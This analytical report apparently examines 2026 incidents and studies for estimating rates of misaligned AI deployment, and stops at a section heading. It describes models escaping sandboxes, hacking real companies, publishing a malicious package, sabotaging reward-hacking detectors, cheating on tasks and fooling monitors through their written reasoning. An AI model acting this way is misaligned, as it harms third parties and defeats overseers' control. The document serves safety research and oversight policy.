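Reward hacking would be a much bigger problem if it made a model behave badly elsewhere as well as cheat on programming tests. Anthropic tested whether this happens in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it started to do worse on tests for other misbehaviour, such as pretending to share its developer's aims and cooperating with malicious people. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations,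 but some misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came largely from the model learning to do something it understood to be forbidden. The experiment does not show how often a model would develop this behaviour without help, because the researchers had supplied the cheats.

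A later experiment removed some of that doubt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model in the company's large Opus class on 80 real training environments. Earlier models had cheated in some of these environments, and reviewers had found that the rest were open to cheating. Anthropic then tested the new model in simulations based partly on the security incidents of summer 2026, with another AI model simulating the computer systems. The new model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader.

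Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most useful because it isolates the effect of the 80 environments fairly well. But all of those environments were flawed, whereas normal training would mix flawed environments with sound ones, and every attack took place in a simulation. The result shows that reward hacking can cause this kind of misbehaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

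Flawed environments are not unusual, though. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that did not work. It brought them back only once they were fixed, but later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws contributed to its own incidents that summer, but does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

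### Stopping training, and starting again

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. OpenAI said the pause covered its latest models "intended for deployment". It had already stopped all work on the research model behind the intrusion. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

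The next escape happened on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model was working on a research question in a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. The model found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

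In August, OpenAI had told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert was in that category, the response took several times as long as the rule allowed. Detection had improved greatly since May, when the activity went on for weeks, but the means of stopping a run had not improved as much.

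On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it announced a second pause. The pause covered training, evaluations, and any use of its most capable models with tools, so it reduced the company's exposure to risk from internal use as well as from training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future. The company decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

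On 23 October, OpenAI said that it had resumed training its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted four weeks at most. OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better to find such weaknesses in a deliberate attack than in a training run, but they show how hard it is to be sure that a run is offline. It is unclear whether the large run on hold since August was among those that resumed.

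### Is each checkpoint a separate model?

Training changes a model constantly, so anyone counting models in training has to decide what counts as one model. Even a single attempt at a task may not belong to one version. In ROME's training system, an agent could begin an attempt under one set of weights and finish it after the training software had produced newer ones. The system discarded attempts that had fallen too far behind the newest weights.

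Counting every checkpoint as a model gives absurd results, because the total depends mainly on how often a company saves checkpoints. Suppose a company saves one checkpoint a day during a 60-day run, and a fault appears on day 40 and remains. The analyst would record 21 misaligned models. If the company saved one every hour, the analyst would record about 500 for the same fault.

Yet checkpoints from the same run can differ in important ways. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behavior, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments.

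A sensible compromise is to treat one continuous run as one model and record the dates on which it had the fault. A branch becomes a separate model when the developer gives it different further training. OpenAI uses roughly this distinction. It describes the third model in the July events as distinct from Astra because the later stages of their training differed, although both came from the same family. By this rule, the model that escaped on 20 September and its replacement are two models, and the replacement adds to a count of misaligned models only if it is misaligned too.

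### Whether a training run should count

The case for counting training runs is that a model's actions have real effects even while it is still learning. ROME's agent used computing power that somebody had to pay for, and OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials on another company's website.

One objection to counting training runs as deployment is that nobody has put the model to use. Deployment normally means that somebody relies on a system to do a job, whereas a developer usually throws away the work an agent does in training and keeps only what the model learned. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI likewise treats research as a stage before both internal and external deployment. This is a good reason not to call a training run a deployment in ordinary speech, but a weaker reason to leave training out of a risk estimate, since an agent can cause damage whether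 or not anybody wants its work. Reporting training events on a separate line would keep them in the estimate without changing the usual meaning of "deployment".

Another objection is that most training runs don't affect any outside system, so counting them all would make the few important events hard to find among the many harmless ones. The whole-lifecycle count deals with this by including only runs in which the model can act on real systems. But the cases show that a developer may be wrong about which runs those are.

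| Case | Access the developer intended | What the agent reached outside | Included if outside access had to be intended | Included if the agent had to reach an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 May 2026 | No internet | Nothing | No | No |
| OpenAI, 13 May 2026 | Controlled internet access | Hugging Face's website | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, by 26 May 2026 | No internet in many environments | The internet | Mostly no | Yes |
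| ROME | Sandbox with restricted network access | An outside address | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | No internet | An outside chatbot | No | Yes |

A training run that can damage the developer's own shared systems should count as deployment, because those are real systems. If runs were judged by what the developer intended, most of the cases that make training worth counting would be left out. Judging them by what the agent reached is better, but it would still exclude the 8 May run, in which the agent tried to misuse a service that the rest of OpenAI's research relied on. Agents brought down that same service in July.

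The rate also depends on which runs are included in the denominator. Suppose a company carries out 50 training runs on machines connected to shared services, and agents get out in three of them. The rate is 3 in 50, or 6 per cent. If the analyst includes only runs known to have leaked, the rate is 3 in 3, because the company learned of each leak from the agents' misbehaviour. The analyst therefore has to decide which runs to include based on how their machines are connected, before looking at what the agents did.

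## Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It selected evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not the model had misbehaved. By October it had published three sets of findings.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

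*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. That was too many for people to read quickly, so the company used AI agents to search them. Within a day, staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day.

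All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the filters that protect released versions.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it wanted from its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records and credentials, and deleted a user's account. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three.
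- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

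The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so none had gone unnoticed for more than four months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face had detected its intruders within days, but the only evidence of these incidents was in Anthropic's own files. Until then, as Anthropic admitted in August, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had taken place.

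### A fourth incident and a much wider search

The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. A fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish. It found a machine that belonged to a third party, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it reached the limit on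 how much text it could process. Anthropic took between six and eight months to discover the incident.

The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

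The groups that Anthropic lists for the 481 million transcripts are its security testers' transcripts, many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. None of these is customer traffic, so the result is mildly reassuring about training runs but gives almost no evidence about what released models do for customers.

The search could also have missed incidents. Finding four known incidents again is only a small test of its sensitivity, since a search that catches 80 per cent of incidents would find all four about 41 per cent of the time. AI reviewers can also be misled by the written reasoning of the model they are reviewing. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything around it was simulated.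 The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the written reasoning was removed.

The published total of four includes only events that met the high threshold of "similar or worse severity", so the search could have found thousands of milder events without changing it.

### Four incidents, seven runs

| Model | Runs | Date of incident | Outside systems affected | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
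| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | April 2026 or later | One company's web application | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | April 2026 or later | 15 systems that installed the package, and one security firm's database | 24 July |
| Internal research model | 1 | April 2026 or later | One company's systems | 24 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | January 2026 | One third party's machine | August |

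The four Opus 4.7 runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for the fictional one. Because the runs shared a cause, counting them as four incidents would overstate the number of separate failures. To estimate how likely Opus 4.7 was to do this in that exercise, an analyst should count runs, but would also need the number of runs in which the model left the real company alone.

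All seven runs were evaluations, so only the whole-lifecycle count includes the events. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) calls the tests "pre-deployment", which is accurate if deployment means release.

Counting models gives a different answer. Outsiders have since used Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so both belong in all three counts if the analyst considers the released versions misaligned. The research model was a prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release, and it belongs in the internal-use count only if staff also used it for work. Opus 4.6 is hard to classify because the version that misbehaved was an early checkpoint, and customers got a later one.

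### Badly built tests or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. It argued that the models had been misled because they had read that there was no internet, and so "arguably reasonably" took the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

Several outsiders also blamed the tests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) pointed to preventable weaknesses in environments people had built. Even after the September report, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

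Anthropic had changed its own position by then. On 31 August it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it described in detail on 9 September. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also conceded that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

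Experiments on the transcripts were the main reason for the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently read the evidence correctly but did not do so while working on the task.

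The researchers also restarted the run from key points after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

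The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real and treated access as permitted. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it accessed the company's site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases it only read the site. With an explicit instruction from the operator, the share fell to zero.

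In July, Anthropic tentatively took the research model's stopping by itself as a sign that newer models might handle such situations better. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment it stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but the original outcome seems to have been partly luck. In another replay, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone, which suggests that having this option would have helped a good deal.

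Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. It had trained two versions of the model. The first practised on some deliberately impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The second skipped these tasks and was also penalised for asking users unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that dropping the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the misalignment. If employees used both versions for real work, the internal-use count should also include the rejected one, which customers never received.

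In an incident separate from the four, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Because the access was intentional, it is hard to blame such incidents on misconfiguration alone.

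Both explanations are partly right. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic says, but a more careful model would have done much less damage in the same leaky environment. The difference matters for a risk estimate because a fault in a test environment stays there, whereas a tendency in the model remains when the company's staff, and later its customers, use it.

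What the models believed matters less for deciding whether they were misaligned. Either way, they were misaligned only in the broad sense, because Anthropic found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done.

### What 82 per cent measures

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise based on the incidents. A model could solve it only by going outside the permitted scope, and another AI system simulated the surrounding computers and people. Anthropic ran the exercise 150 times and recorded how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5, both newer models.

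A second set of simulated tasks involved ordinary software work that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
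| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. The AI system running the simulation was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the figures. Every run also contained an impossible task, and Anthropic does not know how often customers or staff set impossible tasks with such unclear permissions. If, hypothetically, one job in 10,000 were like this and Mythos 5 behaved exactly as it did in the exercise, it would do something severely harmful in about one job in 12,000.

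Another problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that does something harmful in a convincing simulation might also do it in reality, as Mythos 5 did, but one that has spotted a poor simulation may just be treating it as a game. Anthropic cannot fully separate these cases. The runs also lacked Anthropic's production safeguards, and it found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its generally available models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

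Comparing the models is more useful, because they all faced the same exercise. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than its successors. The gap between 31 and 33 per cent is about three runs, which is too few to show a difference. Even the ranking depends on the scenario, since Sonnet 4.6 was well behind Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise but tried to leave its sandbox more often.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried it out, but the model it had trained on 80 flawed environments did so in 38 per cent of runs.

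### METR's investigation

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published the results.

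It has published two other reviews of Anthropic since then, and neither replaces this one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's own report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

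METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on much deeper access, but it examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

So the total of four incidents still depends on Anthropic's own searches. But the planned investigation has made that total more complete, because staff found the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

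### Forms on real websites

The third set of findings concerned milder behaviour, and unlike the first two it included internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, sorts the cases into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have
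- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

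One of them became public anyway. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that customers had been using since 2025, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form there to say it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so it probably did not send detectives after a false lead. The police still objected that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

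According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic warned the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the form.

It is unclear whether the event belongs to evaluation or internal use. It belongs to evaluation if the example tasks were a test of Haiku 4.5, but if Anthropic wanted them for another purpose, such as training material, the model was doing a job for the company and the event belongs to internal use. All three counts include the model as a deployed model because it was already on sale. It is doubtful that one false form makes it misaligned, since it was instructed to find things to do on random pages and do them.

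The model sent the tip seven weeks before Anthropic reported in September that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. Either the search did not include this run, it missed the tip, or the tip was too mild to mention. The October report describes its cases as examples, so adding them up would not give a total for milder events either.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should reduce such events in testing, but it does not apply to staff who use Claude on the web for their work.

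### Tens of thousands of incidents

Between Anthropic's September and October reports, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than the numbers in Anthropic's reports. The article treats the scale as a sign that AI companies have trouble controlling their models.

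Even if Anthropic missed a few cases, that would not explain the gap between four and tens of thousands. The larger figure covers more than one company and includes cases that people were still investigating, some of which may turn out to be harmless. It is almost certainly also based on a much looser definition of an incident.

Deliberate stress tests alone can produce large incident counts. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 123 of 150 runs, none of which touched a real system. A company that logged each harmful run as an incident would add about 123 incidents from a single experiment. The count also depends on the unit, since a few intrusions like the one at Hugging Face would add up to tens of thousands of incidents if each action were counted separately.

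An analyst should therefore not use the Axios figure as a count of misaligned deployments or add it to Anthropic's four. To use it at all, the analyst would need to know how many of the incidents reached a real system and how many happened in tests designed to provoke them.

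## METR's assessment of unreleased models at four companies

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records in the summer of 2026 because something had already gone wrong. METR had begun looking inside the companies before that. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see unpublished information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the three conclusions it reached in May:

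- Agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.
- They could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.
- Sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

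METR uses "deployment" here in a different sense from the three counts. A rogue deployment is one that the model's agents start for themselves after the company has deployed the model to its staff.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested one model at a time, often shortly before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, calls such assessments one-off snapshots that stay valid for an unknown length of time. It also reports no known established precedent for assessing an AI company's internal processes.

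METR had been planning an alternative to tests tied to a model's release for some months. Its *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combining the results into a public report on the whole industry. This suits misalignment better because the danger from an agent inside a company depends on what the agent can access and who is monitoring it, as well as on the model. It also covers models that the company never releases.

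*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. METR had access to the models' written reasoning when it tested them, and it wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR thinks this access let it estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

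METR sorts the public report's six key findings into means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them).

### Means: strong engineers, poor conspirators

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. It also considered what the companies told it and what agents had conspicuously failed to do in the real world. METR found that where progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or making code run faster, agents could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

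80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a career advice group, describes two tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 got four days of internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible, and earned nothing in any of four runs. In the other, Anthropic's best internal models were asked to tell 16 effective strategies against the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and scored near chance. With only 32 strategies to judge, a model that was right 60 per cent of the time would average about 19 correct answers, and pure guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five.

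An agent could therefore obtain about as much computing power as the employee it worked for, run other agents on it and escape casual notice. Staying hidden for weeks is much harder, because the agent has to complete many steps without a serious mistake. If it needs 50 steps and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 8 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 61 per cent. The example is invented and real steps are not independent, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability could remove most of the protection that this difficulty provides.

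### Motive: finishing the task

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, deceived people or both, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter that campaigns for federal oversight. The incidents came from published system cards, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated each one on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection.

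Agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. This figure excludes runs in which the agent cheated and still failed. The rate depends heavily on task difficulty. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. 80,000 Hours points out that companies report much lower rates because cheating becomes this common only when a task is very difficult or impossible. The ExploitGym agents at OpenAI also faced such tasks that July.

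One mild incident suggests why an agent might start a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that the scoring program checked only its answers, and went online to find a free model to use instead. An agent short of computing power could follow the same reasoning and take some without permission.

Wanting to finish a task is a narrower motive than the word "rogue" suggests. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's evidence does not support the claim in Secure AI Now that only a gap in capability separates cheating to finish a task from subverting oversight to stay autonomous. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a job, however capable, has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards unless it also wants autonomy.

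METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. That was sensible, because it is hard to tell whether a model treats a simulation as real. But it means the finding depends on incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report.

### Opportunity: staff permissions and patchy monitoring

The companies described their internal use qualitatively. Anthropic told METR that AI wrote a large percentage of its code and that its researchers now spent more time directing and reviewing agents. Google reported AI assistance in almost all work that involved writing code, and OpenAI said AI use was part of its day-to-day research and development.

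Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents did. Controls were sometimes stricter for the most sensitive assets. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions could not get the weights alone. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it by May 2026, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind.

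METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality. It had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but someone could disable or fool it. To test this, METR had a researcher, David Rein, spend three weeks inside Anthropic in March investigating whether a misaligned agent could start a rogue deployment there without getting caught.

Rein concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was not likely to catch a given rogue action. But an agent would need many such actions to achieve much, and Rein expected Anthropic to notice within days, or at most weeks, and to undo most of the damage. The monitors can read an agent's written reasoning, and METR adds that they would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading Rein's notes in the same way. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

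This was one person's judgement of part of one company's system. Anthropic may look worse than the other companies only because it was the first to invite such a test.

The reassuring half of the conclusion relies on models having to write down their reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models needed to do this for hard tasks, and the companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Charnock and colleagues have since cited tests that weaken this support, in which OpenAI's Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its written reasoning contained.

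### What the companies could keep back

Because the companies had the right to approve evidence, readers cannot always tell what the report leaves out. Charnock and colleagues note that it omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Secure AI Now adds that a company could redact its own appendix, or withdraw from the exercise without any public record that it had taken part.

METR had seen the evidence that companies withheld from the public, so its conclusions could take that evidence into account. The omissions matter less to readers who trust METR's judgement than to those who want to use the data to calculate something, such as a frequency.

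Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued for publishing much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to share enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views. This would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that limited staff and the protection of trade secrets rule out full transparency. Cotra concedes Secure AI Now's main point, that conclusions are worth more when readers can check them, though the essay is not a reply to Secure AI Now.

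Secure AI Now blames the gaps on voluntary cooperation rather than on METR's design, and wants Congress to require companies to provide what METR had to request. In its report, METR urges developers and policymakers to establish frequent, independent assessments. Compulsory assessments would also help with selection bias, since the four companies chose to take part. Companies with weak controls have less reason to volunteer, so the report may give too favourable a picture of the industry. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, for example, did not take part.

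### How quickly the findings aged

METR's report, published on 19 May, covered February and March. It therefore did not include the note-passing among OpenAI's agents, which began a week before publication.

For weeks, those agents did things that OpenAI had not authorised and did not fully understand, though they were not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself. In July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion within about a day of finding suspicious activity in its own systems. Both the weeks of unauthorised activity and the quick link to the intrusion fit METR's view that agents could escape casual notice but not a determined investigation. They only weakly confirm it, because a rogue deployment that stayed hidden would not be on record.

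The models METR tested are also out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. It does not show whether agents have improved at stealth and strategic judgement, and METR's reassurance depended on their being weak at both. A second round of tests would be the obvious way to find out.

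80,000 Hours said in May that METR planned to repeat the exercise later in the year with any willing company. No second *Frontier Risk Report* appears to have come out by early December. In October, METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a narrower pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

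Independent evaluators may get better terms of access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host them with access like an employee's, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised that this access will be ongoing. Jurkovic and colleagues, who did their October review of Anthropic's risk report under the older terms, expect future terms to differ.

Charnock and colleagues think assessment should now be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company's agents, permissions and monitors change between visits, and a company that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. They acknowledge that a permanent presence takes up scarce staff and may bring evaluators too close to the companies they assess.

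Some models are used internally for only a short time before they are announced, which is another reason to visit often. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. If evaluators look only at the models in use on one random day in each half-year, they have about a 23 per cent chance of finding a model used for that long. Visiting quarterly raises the chance to 46 per cent. Evaluators could avoid missing such models by asking for a list of every model that staff had used since the last visit.

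### What a frequency estimate could take from it

An analyst would want a periodic assessment to provide such a list, a measure of exposure, and a record of incidents. The published findings supply parts of each.

| What the analyst needs | What METR has published | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every model that staff used, with dates | Results from tests of the companies' most capable internal models | A full list, and the dates on which staff use began and ended |
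| Hours of use, or the number of agent runs | Descriptions of how widely staff used agents | Figures for each company |
| Incidents during staff use | 44 incidents, with details of each | The total number of runs, and some assurance that the list is complete |

METR does not say whether it tested Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff started using the model on 24 February. The companies may not be able to supply the missing figures, since METR found that they differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal computing use.

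The 44 incidents can't be used to calculate a monthly rate per company, because METR gathered some of them from its own tests and from system cards, which do not all describe staff use or cover the same two months. Adding the 44 to the companies' own totals would also count some events twice. For example, the incident in which an agent saw the correct answer and made its own look less precise appears to be the Mythos Preview case that Anthropic had already published.

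METR's findings are more useful for the other half of the calculation, how often deploying a misaligned model leads to serious harm. METR studied what a misaligned agent could do inside a company and concluded that, in early 2026, such an agent might get started but probably would not get far. METR gave no probability, so its conclusion supports a low figure for that period but not a specific one.

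The report also suggests a different surrogate end state, rogue deployment, which is closer to loss of control than the internal use of a misaligned model. It is also easier to recognise, because an investigator can establish whether anyone knew about and permitted the agents' activity without having to determine the model's goals. Under the broad definition of misalignment, one instance of deliberate cheating is enough to count a model as misaligned, and METR found that agents routinely cheated on hard tasks. A count of misaligned models in internal use could therefore include nearly all the models in internal use.

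A drawback of a yearly count is that it would include only rogue deployments discovered later, because they are by definition unknown to the company when they begin. The count would therefore need an estimate of how many the monitors missed. Exercises like Rein's could help with that estimate if METR repeated them at several companies and published the proportion of attempts each company caught.

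## What laws and company policies count

California's main AI safety law defines deployment as release, but it requires large developers to report on the risk from models that only their staff use. New York has adopted the same approach. The European Union's rules probably cover some internal use. A bill in the US Congress would not count anything that happens during a structured test.

### California and New York

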